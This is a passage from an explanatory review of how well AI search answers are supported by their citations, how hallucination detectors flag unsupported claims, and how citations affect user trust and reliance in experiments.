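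Among statements with citations that Agnoli and colleagues could check, 47% had support according to HallOumi, a public detector made by Oumi. They then compared it with human judgement on 100 statements and found it too strict. It recognised 76.1% of the statements that people considered supported, and wrongly passed 9.1% of those that people considered unsupported. These rates allow a correction. If *s* is the true share of supported statements, the detector should report

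0.761 × *s* + 0.091 × (1 − *s*)

Setting this equal to the observed 0.471 gives *s* = 0.567, or about 57%. The margin of error is wide (45% to 69%), mainly because the human check was small. Separately, 21% of all statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation.

Health was the best category in the Washington University audit, with 95% of claims supported. The audit team and Agnoli and colleagues tested the same product, five months apart. The HealthBench questions that Agnoli and colleagues used are longer and harder than ordinary searches, but when they looked only at short, single questions, the uncorrected rate rose just three points, to 50%. Their stricter standard probably explains more of the gap. They checked each statement only against the pages cited for it, which is closer to what a reader finds on clicking the link. The 95% figure also comes from only 74 overviews,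 all from trending searches.

### Long research reports

For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Of Grok 3's 200 responses, 154 cited links that led to error pages. The study tested whether the tools could find the source of a given text, not whether a source supported a claim, so these percentages aren't comparable with the later ones.

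Links in AI-written reports now mostly work, but the linked pages often don't support the claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on writing cited research reports, using the researchers' own search software rather than commercial products. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links opened and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% of the citations passed a check of whether the page supported the claim. The scoring was strict because each cited page had to support the claim by itself, and a citation at the end of a passage also had to support the uncited sentences before it.

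When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, including searches, from 2 to 150, the cited sources supported the claims less often. The pass rate fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. They attribute the drop to models mixing up facts when they have to combine many pages.

Finished products have scored higher under other scoring rules. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that citation accuracy on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 demanding research tasks, ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Onweller and colleagues took some of their questions from the same benchmark, so the choice of questions can't fully explain their lower figures.

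Even a well-cited report may lose citations and supported claims when an AI agent revises it. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), OpenAI's research agent lost an average of 7 supported claims and 11 citations when it revised its reports. Another agent, Sonar, omitted all citations from 68% of the reports it rewrote after reviewing its own work.

### What a citation is worth to a reader

A citation is evidence, but not proof, that a source supports the claim, and the strength of that evidence depends on the product and the question. In AI Overviews, Xu and colleagues found that the cited sources failed to support roughly one claim in nine on trending topics. Agnoli and colleagues found that they failed to support about four statements in ten on health questions.

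Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites was largely independent of whether they supported the claims, so readers can't infer much about that support from a source's good reputation. Checking one answer also doesn't establish that the citations will support the answer the next person gets. When the same search produced AI overviews on different days, Google cited exactly the same set of pages in only 0.24% of cases.

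How well citations support an answer's claims is also a poor guide to the answer's overall quality. In the Oumi test, accuracy rose while support fell. Agnoli and colleagues graded the health overviews against the doctors' criteria and found practically no correlation between those grades and the share of supported statements. Overviews without citations scored 40% on accuracy and completeness, and those with citations scored 39%.

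A reader therefore couldn't have picked out the better medical answers by looking for citations. Supported sentences could still be more likely to be true than unsupported ones, because about 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost were for missing content, and an answer can leave out a lot even when every sentence in it has a good source. Google also cited nothing in 18% of its overviews for high-risk questions, such as possible emergencies, compared with 6% for low-risk ones. Among short questions, the gap was smaller, at 7.5% against 4.3%.

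## How unsupported passages are detected

Cited pages often fail to support the text next to them, so some systems check an answer after writing it and mark the doubtful parts. They can do this in two ways. A support detector compares the answer with the retrieved text and marks whatever that text doesn't support. An uncertainty detector estimates the model's confidence in its own words without using the sources. The two methods often mark different passages, though an interface can show both results in the same colour.

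In the answer about George Harrison, a support detector would flag the claim that *Wonderwall Music* was a film soundtrack, because neither passage mentions a film. An uncertainty detector probably wouldn't, because a model trained on many repetitions of this fact would write it every time. An uncertainty detector could flag Harrison's age, 25, even though the passage supports it, because a model that is bad at subtracting dates might write 24 in some attempts and 25 in others. Both detectors would probably miss an age based on a misprinted year of birth, because the passage would support it and the model would calculate the same wrong age each time.

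### Checking each claim against the sources

A support detector that works claim by claim goes through four steps:

1. **Split the answer into claims.** As in the Washington University audit of Google's AI Overviews, a language model rewrites the answer as single statements that make sense alone. It also records which words of the answer each claim came from.
2. **Match each claim to passages.** A search picks out the retrieved passages most likely to bear on the claim. If there are only a few passages, the software can skip the search and use all of them.
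3. **Judge entailment.** A passage entails a claim if anyone who accepts the passage has to accept the claim as well. A model reads both and returns a verdict.
4. **Map the verdict back.** The software looks up the recorded position and marks those words in the answer.

The verdict is usually that the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) adds a fourth label, "supplementary", for sentences that don't count against the answer. A highlighter that marks contradicted and unmentioned claims the same way hides a useful distinction, since contradicted claims are much more likely to be false.

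Errors can enter at every step. If the first step misses a claim, as often happened in the Washington University audit, the detector never marks it. Matching fails when the evidence is spread across several passages. A detector that tests one passage at a time would wrongly mark the claim about the White Album as unsupported, because that claim needs both sources.

Rewritten claims are hard to map back to the answer because they no longer appear there word for word. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, therefore had Claude Opus 4.6 return each claim with the positions of the first and last characters of the matching text. A typical answer contained 12 to 18 claims, which often overlapped, so the same word could belong to both a claim that passed and one that failed. Marking whole sentences avoids this conflict but is crude. In their tests, sentence boundaries located only 48%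 of the claims, even though a 30% overlap counted as a match.

According to *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026), some commercial detectors return only one score for the whole answer, and others mark fragments without giving the evidence. The paper proposes a system that also links each marked fragment to the relevant text in the source, which a reader would need to check whether the mark is correct.

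### Detectors trained on marked answers

Another way to build a support detector is to train it on answers in which people have marked the unsupported parts. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built the standard collection, *RAGTruth*. They gathered 17,790 answers from six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, which were given source texts and asked to answer everyday questions, summarise news or describe restaurants and bars. Two annotators read each answer next to its source and marked every passage that conflicted with the source or had no basis in it.

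One question was how to prepare for an ultrasound. According to the source, 3D scans are best done between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model's answer included the advice to go "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the annotators marked those words as conflicting with the source. Across the collection, though, text with no basis in the source was much more common than text that conflicted with it, especially in answers to questions.

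The annotators also marked statements that were probably true but missing from the source, such as the real name of a local officer. Niu and colleagues gave these a separate tag, "implicit truth", so developers can decide whether to count them.

A trained detector can check an answer without splitting it into claims. *LettuceDetect* (2025) takes the source, the question and the answer together as input and gives each token of the answer (a word or a piece of one) a probability of being unsupported. Software then joins neighbouring tokens that score above 50% into a span. The method is simple, but the version described in the paper can process at most 4,096 tokens at a time, which a few long web pages would exceed.

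Niu and colleagues used their data to train a detector based on Llama-2-13B, then compared it with GPT-4-turbo, which had only written instructions to work from. They scored the marked text character by character.

| | GPT-4-turbo with instructions | Trained Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers that it flagged | 98% | 81% |
| Flagged answers that were bad | 47% | 77% |
| Unsupported text that it marked | 61% | 50% |
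| Marked text that was unsupported | 18% | 56% |

GPT-4-turbo and the trained detector were both much better at detecting that an answer contained an error than at locating it. More than four fifths of the text that GPT-4-turbo marked was supported. The trained detector wrongly marked far less text but missed half of the unsupported text, and it was worse at finding subtle errors than obvious ones.

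These are old models, and newer ones judge single claims much better. The one in the Washington University audit judged about 96% of claims correctly. But newer models still tend to mark too much. *LEMON* (2026) used the model Qwen2.5-32B to mark unsupported text in new answers to the RAGTruth questions. Most of the marks were correct, but the model's main error was marking supported text, particularly in list-like answers.

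People don't fully agree on which passages are unsupported, which limits how accurately a detector can be measured. The two RAGTruth annotators agreed on 92% of answers but only 79% of spans. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, individual annotators were about 77% accurate even after two rounds of training, and labels that two annotators agreed on were 89% accurate. A detector that scores 80% against a single annotator's labels may therefore be more or less accurate than its score.

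### Token probabilities

Uncertainty detectors don't need sources. The kind that needs the least computation uses the probabilities that a language model already assigns to every possible next token before writing one. If the token it picked had a probability of 5%, the model could easily have written something else, which would have been unlikely at 95%.

It is hard to turn hundreds of these probabilities into a useful warning. Averaging them over the whole answer can hide one wrong date among many predictable words. Using only the lowest probability can flag correct text, because it may belong to a rare name or an unusual turn of phrase. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues point out that "born in 1879 in Ulm" is hard to predict word by word but correct.

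Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Lowest Span Confidence*, look for a middle course. Their method averages the token probabilities within each word, then averages each pair of neighbouring words, and keeps the lowest pair in the answer. If those two words have average probabilities q₁ and q₂, the risk score is

risk = −log((q₁ + q₂) / 2)

One model answered a question about Vietnam and India by writing "France opposed Indian involvement in the Vietnam War." According to the sources, India had opposed American involvement. The least probable pair of words was "opposed Indian", with a risk of 5.89, or an average probability of about 0.3% for the two words. Ranked by that pair, the answer was in the top 0.1% for risk, but the average over the whole answer put it in the lower half.

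Researchers often compare detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 50% and perfect ranking scores 100%. On four sets of questions with known answers, and with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the word-pair method averaged 79% to 80%. Using the lowest single token scored about 75%, and using the average over the whole answer scored 62% to 64%.

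The method did far worse on RAGTruth, where the task is to find unsupported text. Its AUROC was 59%, and the two simpler scores fell below 50%. These low figures are unsurprising, because a model can easily assign high confidence to a claim that is missing from its sources. Averaging over whole sentences instead of word pairs gave 67%, so two words may be too small a unit for long answers written from sources. The method was even weaker at highlighting. In answers that contained unsupported text, the lowest-scoring word pair overlapped with it only 14% of the time.

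### Agreement across repeated answers

Token probabilities mix up doubt about facts with doubt about wording. To separate them, a developer can ask the model the same question many times and see whether the claim comes back. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues generated one main answer and then 20 more with random variation. Claude Opus 4.6 compared each claim in the main answer with each of the 20 others, using much the same verdicts as a support detector: supported, contradicted or not mentioned. The difference is that it compared the claim with the model's own other answers and not with a source. The score is

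uncertainty = contradicting answers / (contradicting answers + supporting answers)

Suppose the main answer gives Harrison's age as 25. Of the 20 other answers, 12 agree, 4 give a different age and 4 don't mention it. Answers that don't mention the claim don't count, because leaving something out isn't evidence against it, so the uncertainty is 4 / 16, or 0.25.

To test how well this score identifies false claims, five annotators checked 2,000 claims against outside references such as Wikipedia and academic papers. Of the claims that scored below 0.2, 5.8% were false, compared with 87.6% of those that scored 0.8 or more. However, 22% of the claims that scored 0.5 or more were correct. The researchers examined 45 of these correct claims and found that the repeated answers did conflict in 40. The score had therefore usually detected real uncertainty in the model's answers, even though the claims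 were true.

This method is too slow for many products. In a timing test by Qiao and colleagues, generating one answer to each of 100 questions took 11 seconds. Generating seven answers to each took 31 seconds, and comparing them brought the total to 56 seconds.

Asking the model how sure it is takes less compute but works badly. When Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues had Qwen3-14B judge its own claims, it labeled 94% of them true, and the resulting AUROC was 53%.

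### Reading the model's internal states

While a model writes, it computes a long list of numbers for each token at each of its layers. A probe is a small separate network that uses these numbers to predict something about the text. It is meant to provide the benefit of comparing repeated answers while the model generates only one.

SpanUQ, the probe built by Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, has about 25 million parameters, less than 0.2% as many as the 14-billion-parameter model it is attached to. It uses the internal states from three of the model's 40 layers, somewhat past the middle, where earlier tests had shown the strongest signal. Each of its 32 slots searches the answer for one claim, then outputs where the claim begins and ends and how uncertain it is. The probe discards slots that find no claim, then refines its estimates once. The researchers trained it on about 17,500 answers to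 predict the uncertainty score from the 20 repeated answers, so that a product wouldn't have to generate them. The probe adds under 3% to the time the model needs.

The probe's AUROC was 94% for Qwen3-14B and 91% to 94% for four other open models. SelfCheckGPT, an established method based on repeated answers, scored 81%, and a method based on token probabilities scored 60%. These figures measure how well each method predicts disagreement among the model's own answers, which favors the probe because it had learned to predict that. SelfCheckGPT was also at a disadvantage because the researchers gave each answer one overall score and applied it to every claim in that answer.

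The probe also did best when tested against human judgement, which is a fairer test. Of the 2,000 claims checked, 18.6% were false. After the researchers removed the fifth that each method rated most uncertain, the share of false claims among the rest fell to 10.5% with the probe, 15.2% with token probabilities and 16.1% with SelfCheckGPT.

A probe needs access to the model's internal states, which companies with closed models don't normally give to outside developers, and each model needs its own probe. The SpanUQ tests used questions and requests for biographies without retrieved documents, so they don't show how well SpanUQ works when a model writes from sources, as search assistants do. *CORTEX* (2026) uses internal states to detect errors in retrieval-augmented answers specifically.

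### Errors the model makes confidently

All these uncertainty methods miss errors that the model makes with confidence. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) explain in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that methods based on repeated answers detect inconsistency, so they cannot detect when a model is consistently wrong.

In the human check of the 20-answer method, 8.6% of claims with an uncertainty below 0.5 were false. Most claims scored low, so these errors made up about 39% of all false claims. A probe trained on the same scores learns to rate such errors as safe. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues hope that internal states may encode uncertainty that doesn't appear in the text. This is plausible, but the probe's results give it limited support, since 6.3% of claims were false even among the 40% that the probe rated most certain.

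Token probabilities do worse. Qiao and colleagues selected the RAGTruth answers that contained unsupported text but were written with at least as much model confidence as a typical good answer. They set the word-pair method's cut-off to flag 10% of good answers. It then caught 9.4% of these confident errors, about the same as flagging answers at random.

One of the missed answers gave instructions for baking hard-boiled eggs for 15 to 20 minutes in an oven at 300 °F, but the sources gave no oven instructions. Both the word-pair method and the average over the whole answer rated it among the safest 1% of answers.

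A support detector has a good chance of catching the error about the eggs, since it only has to detect that the passages don't mention an oven. This is the main argument for checking support whenever sources are available. It isn't a complete solution because, as Müller and colleagues point out, a language model used as a judge has its own failings. If the judge has learned the same falsehood as the model that wrote the answer, it may mark a passage as supporting the claim when it doesn't.

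### What a threshold does

A detector produces a score, and a developer must choose the score above which text is marked. Lowering this threshold catches more errors but also marks more good text. The published results for SpanUQ show this trade-off. The table starts from the human-checked claims, of which 18.6% were false. The fourth column comes from Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, and the others were calculated from it. The last column assumes that errors are independent.

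| Share of claims marked | False claims caught | Marked claims that are false | Unmarked claims that are false | Chance that a 20-claim answer hides a false one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | n/a | 18.6% | 98% |
| 20% | 55% | 51% | 10.5% | 83% |
| 40% | 75% | 35% | 7.9% | 62% |
| 60% | 86% | 27% | 6.3% | 40% |

Marking a fifth of the claims catches over half of the false ones, and about half of the marks are correct. Marking more claims produces more false alarms for each additional error caught. When 60% of the text is marked, nearly three-quarters of the marks are wrong, and 40% of long answers still contain an unmarked false claim.

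In a small test by Agnoli and colleagues, the support detector HallOumi, set at one threshold, caught about 91% of unsupported statements and wrongly marked about 24% of supported ones. If it checked 100 claims, 11 of them unsupported (the share in Google's AI Overviews), it would mark 10 of those 11 and 21 of the 89 supported claims. Only about a third of the 31 marks would be right, and just one of the 69 unmarked claims would be unsupported. At these rates, an answer with 20 claims would have about six marks, four of them wrong, and an 18% chance of containing an unmarked unsupported claim.

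A detector that marks fewer claims reverses this. Suppose it had the error rates from the 20-answer comparison, where 61% of false claims were caught and 4% of true ones were wrongly marked. Those rates are for false claims, not unsupported ones, so this is only an illustration. The detector would mark about 10 of the 100 claims, and roughly two thirds of the marks would be right. But about 5% of the unmarked claims would be unsupported, and a 20-claim answer would have a 59% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim that the detector missed. Because unsupported claims tend to cluster, fewer answers would contain a missed one than these figures suggest, but those that did would often contain several.

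How likely a mark is to be correct also depends on how common errors are. Across the collections of answers in *RAGBench* (2024), the share of answers with unsupported content ranged from about 1% to 20% or slightly less. If the share of unsupported claims varied as much, about half of HallOumi's marks would be correct at 20%, but only one in 27 at 1%. As the system that writes the answers improves, a larger share of the detector's marks are false alarms, unless the developer raises the threshold for marking a claim.

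An answer with no marks can still contain unsupported text, and how often it does can depend on the model that wrote it. Niu and colleagues looked at answers in which their trained detector had found nothing wrong. Of these, 19% of the answers from two weak models contained unsupported text, compared with 5% of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold by how serious an error would be. They propose marking claims that score above about 0.3 out of 1 in medical or legal work, 0.5 in customer service and 0.7 in creative writing. These are starting points, and a threshold that suits one kind of question may not suit another. Qiao and colleagues chose thresholds for the word-pair method on one set of questions and applied them to others. The method's accuracy, averaged over good and bad answers, was 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

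The word-pair method is also more likely to flag a correct answer if the answer is long. It judges each answer by its lowest-scoring word pair, and a long answer has more chances to contain an odd but correct phrase. With the threshold set to catch 80% of wrong answers, the method flagged 30% of correct answers in the shortest quarter and 71% in the longest.

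## What citations do to trust and reliance

In experiments, people generally rate AI answers as more trustworthy when they include citations. Higher ratings alone don't show that citations help, and only a few researchers have shown people both right and wrong answers and recorded which ones they accepted. Their results are more encouraging, but the citations they used were better than the ones people often get from real products.

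### Answers to people's own questions

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built a question-answering website for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* and recruited 303 people to use it in March 2024. Each person typed in ten of their own questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and software cut them to three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see zero, one or five citations per answer, shown as numbers in brackets. The software searched Google for the finished answer and cited the top results, so even the "valid" citations were only search results that looked relevant. Some people instead got random citations, which were links found for other participants' questions. Moving the mouse over a number showed the web address.

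Answers without citations received an average rating of 7.73, compared with 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for those with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. Ding and colleagues had expected answers with five citations to rate higher than those with one, and suggest that a single citation may be enough to reassure people.

They also ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding others, such as age and education, constant. Valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations, and trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with valid ones.

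The regression only weakly supports the abstract's claim that even random citations raised trust. Subtracting 0.27 from 0.39 leaves random citations about 0.13 points above no citations, and Ding and colleagues don't report a test of that difference. Judging by the spread of the ratings and the size of the groups, the margin of error is about 0.2 points either way, so the true effect could be zero. The only direct comparison they report covers random citations that people checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, compared with 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not statistically significant. This comparison is also a poor test, because people were more likely to check answers they trusted less.

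The lower ratings for random citations are odd, because a random citation looked exactly like a valid one until someone moved the mouse over it. People did so for only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). Even if all 193 had random citations, an average rating of 7.55 for those answers would explain only a little over half of the 0.27-point gap. People who had discovered a random citation didn't rate later answers lower either.

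Much of the gap may come from chance differences between the 87 people who got random citations and the 110 who got valid ones. The regression treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes every result look more certain than it is. If the gap is mostly chance, the abstract may be right, because unchecked citations look alike and few readers could have known which kind they had. The reported tests would still not support its claim.

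Of the 197 people who saw citations, 83 (42%) checked at least one: 59 of the 101 people with five citations per answer and 24 of the 96 with one. Five citation numbers are also easier to hover over by accident. Even a deliberate check showed only a web address, which can reveal that a page is about the wrong subject but not whether it supports the answer.

Ding and colleagues interpret the results using the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. On this view, a citation reassures people by giving them a chance to check the answer, and those who are reassured don't check. The lower ratings from people who checked fit this account, but they could also mean that seeing the address made people doubt the answer. The study can't separate these explanations.

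Nobody graded the answers, so the study can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. GPT-4 probably got most everyday questions right, in which case a little more trust may have done no harm.

### One bad link among good ones

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 US adults. They collected Google's AI-written answers to nine questions about public issues, including gun control, taxes and vaccines. One group of 785 saw the answers with their clickable references, and another of 814 saw the same text without them. On 7-point scales, people rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, and the researchers averaged the five ratings after reversing the bias scale.

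References had small effects, raising average trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12 points. Relative to the length of the scale, the effect on trust was about a third of the one Ding and colleagues found for valid citations. It was somewhat larger among people without a college degree and those who had never worked in technology.

The effect is probably real, but less certain than the main analysis suggests. That analysis finds a less than one in a thousand probability that chance alone would produce such a difference, but like the regression by Ding and colleagues, it treats ratings by the same person as independent. Li and Aral also randomly reassigned people to groups 500 times. A difference this large appeared by chance in 3% of these trials for trust and 4.4% for sharing.

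To test bad references, Li and Aral replaced one link in seven of the nine answers. The new link was broken in five answers and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each person saw some answers with the original links and some with a replacement. Trust was 0.02 points lower for answers with a bad link, a difference that was not statistically significant. They conclude that references create trust even when they are invalid or hallucinated, and call this a "veneer of rigor".

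Their test supports the narrower conclusion that people didn't react to one bad link when the other references were sound. The researchers didn't test an answer with only invented references, which might have done worse, or just as well if hardly anyone opened the links.

One answer that they left unaltered is more revealing. Asked about government policy to fight inflation, Google included advice to increase spending and cut taxes, which are measures against deflation, and cited an article about how governments fight deflation. This was one of only three questions, out of nine, on which references significantly raised trust. With that many questions, chance may partly explain which three did, but here references did make a partly wrong answer more convincing, even though readers could have spotted the mistake from the cited article's title.

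Some people looked more closely when they had references. They spent about six seconds longer on each page and made slightly more clicks, though Li and Aral counted clicks anywhere on the page, including on the rating questions. The extra time was concentrated in the first three questions, so the researchers checked whether people whose first answer contained a bad link trusted that answer less. They found no sign of this.

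### Citations that pointed to the errors

Li and Aral's readers had to open a page to find a problem, whereas Do and colleagues showed the evidence on the same screen as the answer. The 104 employees saw the half-wrong answer about Beyoncé's films directly above the source paragraph, which they were told to treat as accurate. One design numbered the paragraph's sentences and added matching numbers to the answer. The other coloured the parts of the paragraph that the model had used.

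Both designs raised trust in the system. On a 7-point scale, average trust was 2.63 for the plain version, 3.40 with reference numbers and 3.23 with the coloured source. But the reference numbers led to sentences that contradicted the answer. For example, one of the reference numbers next to the date 2002 led to a sentence that gave 2003. A reader who followed it would have found the error within seconds.

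People also said that both designs made it harder to judge whether the answer was accurate, although the annotations were meant to make this easier. Their average rating for ease of checking fell from 4.29 to 3.81 with either design, and some said they felt overwhelmed and distracted. Do and colleagues suggest letting readers switch the annotations off, or removing them where easy checking matters more than high trust.

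The increase in trust is hard to interpret because everyone saw the designs in the same order. They saw the plain version first, then six versions that marked the errors with colours or scores, and then the two with source annotations. By that point most people presumably knew which parts were wrong. As with the colour-coded designs, they may have given higher ratings because they valued the openness rather than because they believed the answer.

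### Right and wrong answers, with and without sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) recorded whether people accepted an AI system's answers. The researchers gave 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system. The researchers had prepared these answers with ChatGPT so that half were right and half were wrong.

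Some answers were a single sentence, and others continued with a paragraph of supporting details, which Kim and colleagues call an explanation. Half of each kind ended with a list of three clickable sources. Everyone saw each combination once, in random order, and then gave their own final answer. An answer counts as accepted in the table if the person's final answer agreed with it.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
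|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The negative gaps mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This comes from the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues wanted people to need the AI, so they kept only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. On such questions, the wrong answer tends to sound more plausible. The differences between the rows are therefore a better guide to everyday use than the percentages themselves.

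When answers had no explanation, adding sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, so people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better (d-prime rose from about −0.3 to 0.15). Explanations, by contrast, raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

The last two rows are closer to real products, which rarely reply with a single sentence. When answers came with an explanation, adding sources raised acceptance of right answers by only 2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 6. This widened the gap between the two by about 8 points, compared with 16 for answers without an explanation. That difference could be chance, since the researchers found no significant evidence that the effect of sources depended on whether there was an explanation. Even with sources, most people accepted the wrong answers whether or not there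 was an explanation. When there was one, they accepted more than three quarters of them.

Three of the 12 wrong explanations also contradicted themselves, which made them easier to reject. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with self-contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. If all the wrong explanations had been consistent, acceptance would probably have been higher.

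The best format depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment it was right half the time, and people did slightly better with sources alone (53% of final answers correct) than with sources and an explanation (51%). If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would get 69% correct with sources alone and 74% with both. Accuracy would be the same with either format if the AI were right about 57% of the time. Acceptance rates would probably change as people learned how reliable the system was, but Kim and colleagues also say that leaving out the explanation can lower accuracy when the AI has much more knowledge than its users.

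### People who opened the sources

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source, while 45 clicked on at least one for each of the four answers that had sources. Participants clicked on a source in 318 of 1,232 cases (26%), and their decisions were much better in those cases.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No sources available | 72.7% | 80.5% |
| Sources available but not opened | 74.8% | 75.8% |
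| At least one source opened | 81.7% | 63.0% |

When people opened a source, they accepted right answers 19 points more often than wrong ones, but when they left the sources unopened, they accepted both about equally often. Reading the sources may not explain all of this difference, because people chose whether to open them. Those who did may have been more careful to begin with, or may have opened sources for answers they already doubted. The experiment randomised only whether sources were available, so it can show that offering them helped but not how much of the benefit came from opening them.

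Participants' written comments afterwards support both routes. Forty-five said that they had gone against Theta when its answer conflicted with the sources. Others said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, and 29 said that they had rejected answers because they had no sources. Doing so couldn't have helped them in this study, since right and wrong answers lacked sources equally often.

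Checking sources was also slow and unreliable. People spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. After opening one, they still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a later paper on chatbot design, interprets the results similarly, noting that verifying sources improved people's judgement but did not eliminate over-reliance.

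Kim and colleagues had earlier watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. People often had to ask for sources because ChatGPT gave none. When they had sources, they checked them 64% of the time, perhaps because a researcher was watching. In 11 cases people reached the right answer although ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those they had checked a source. One person accepted a wrong answer to a puzzle about a Go board, then learned from a source that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong board size. But in 4 of the 30 cases where people checked sources, they still ended up with a wrong answer from ChatGPT.

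### Why ratings and decisions disagree

Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral seem to show that citations make people more trusting in general, while Kim and colleagues seem to show that sources make them more discerning. Part of the explanation is that they measured different things. Kim and colleagues collected ratings as well as decisions, and for wrong answers the two moved in opposite directions. These are the results for answers without an explanation:

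| Effect of adding sources | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 67% → 73% | 78% → 68% |
| Confidence in own final answer (1 to 7) | 4.55 → 5.50 | 4.92 → 5.43 |
| How well the AI justified its answer (1 to 7) | 2.58 → 4.45 | 2.81 → 3.90 |

With sources, people accepted fewer wrong answers but thought the AI had justified them better. If Kim and colleagues had collected only ratings, their results would have looked much like those of the other two teams. The ratings were still somewhat informative, because they rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. When answers already had an explanation, adding sources raised the justification rating from 5.52 to 5.99 for right answers and barely changed it for wrong ones.

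Sources improved people's decisions but didn't give them much idea of which decisions were good. When Theta was wrong and gave only sources, 32% of people's final answers were correct, yet their average confidence was 5.43 out of 7. Confidence was only slightly higher when Theta was right and gave only sources, even though 73% of final answers were correct in that case.

The other part of the explanation is the quality of the sources. For their experiment, Kim and colleagues collected sources by asking Perplexity, an AI search engine, why each answer was correct, even when the answer was wrong. The sources were still real, relevant and mostly accurate, so someone who opened one for a wrong answer had a good chance of finding that it contradicted the answer.

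Wrong answers in real products often don't come with such helpful sources. The cited page may contain the same mistake, like the misprinted date of birth in the Harrison example, or may not mention the claim at all, which the reader can only find out by searching the whole page. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or useless sources presumably wouldn't help and could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

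The studies also laid out their citations differently. Kim and colleagues listed their sources at the end with the full addresses visible, so people could see without clicking that one of them was, for instance, the CIA's *World Factbook*. Ding and colleagues' participants saw only numbers unless they moved the mouse. Theta's answers also dealt with one question each, so it was clear what to look for on the page. In an AI Overview with a dozen claims, inline citations show which source belongs to which claim, but they also leave the reader with a dozen things to check. None of these experiments compared inline citations with a list at the end, so the benefit Kim and colleagues found may not apply to inline citations.

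### Citations that show the evidence

A citation can also display the evidence itself, so the reader does not have to open a page. Law, Li and colleagues (2026) built such citations for chatbots that analyse how people use a website, in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*. If the chatbot reports that 31.3% of mobile visitors from South Africa abandoned their shopping carts, moving the mouse over the figure opens a panel that shows how it was calculated. The software selected those visitors, found that 67.3% had put something in a cart and 36% had reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first.

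The researchers tested these citations in two experiments with 90 people each. Some participants saw the citations, some saw the program code behind the figures, and some saw no explanation. In one experiment, every claim was correct, and people rated claims with citations as more accurate than claims without an explanation. In the other, some claims contained planted errors, and people who saw citations rated the wrong claims as less accurate than either other group did.

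A useful citation should raise ratings for right claims and lower them for wrong ones. The two effects were found in separate experiments with different tasks, so neither experiment establishes the whole pattern. Calculations are also unusually well suited to citation, because the panel contains everything needed to check the figure, whereas a web page surrounds the relevant sentence with a lot of other text. The panel covers one figure at a time, which may be why people coped with it better than with the annotations that Do and colleagues spread over a whole answer.

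### When only the better answer has sources

Citations can help even readers who never check them, if good answers have them and bad ones don't. Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested a situation like this in *Trust Me on This* by showing 21 crowd workers pairs of answers to the same question and asking which one they trusted more. One answer in each pair drew on relevant documents and covered the question well. The other was weaker because the model had generated it without source documents or from documents that covered only part of the topic. The workers then judged the same pair again with added information about each answer.

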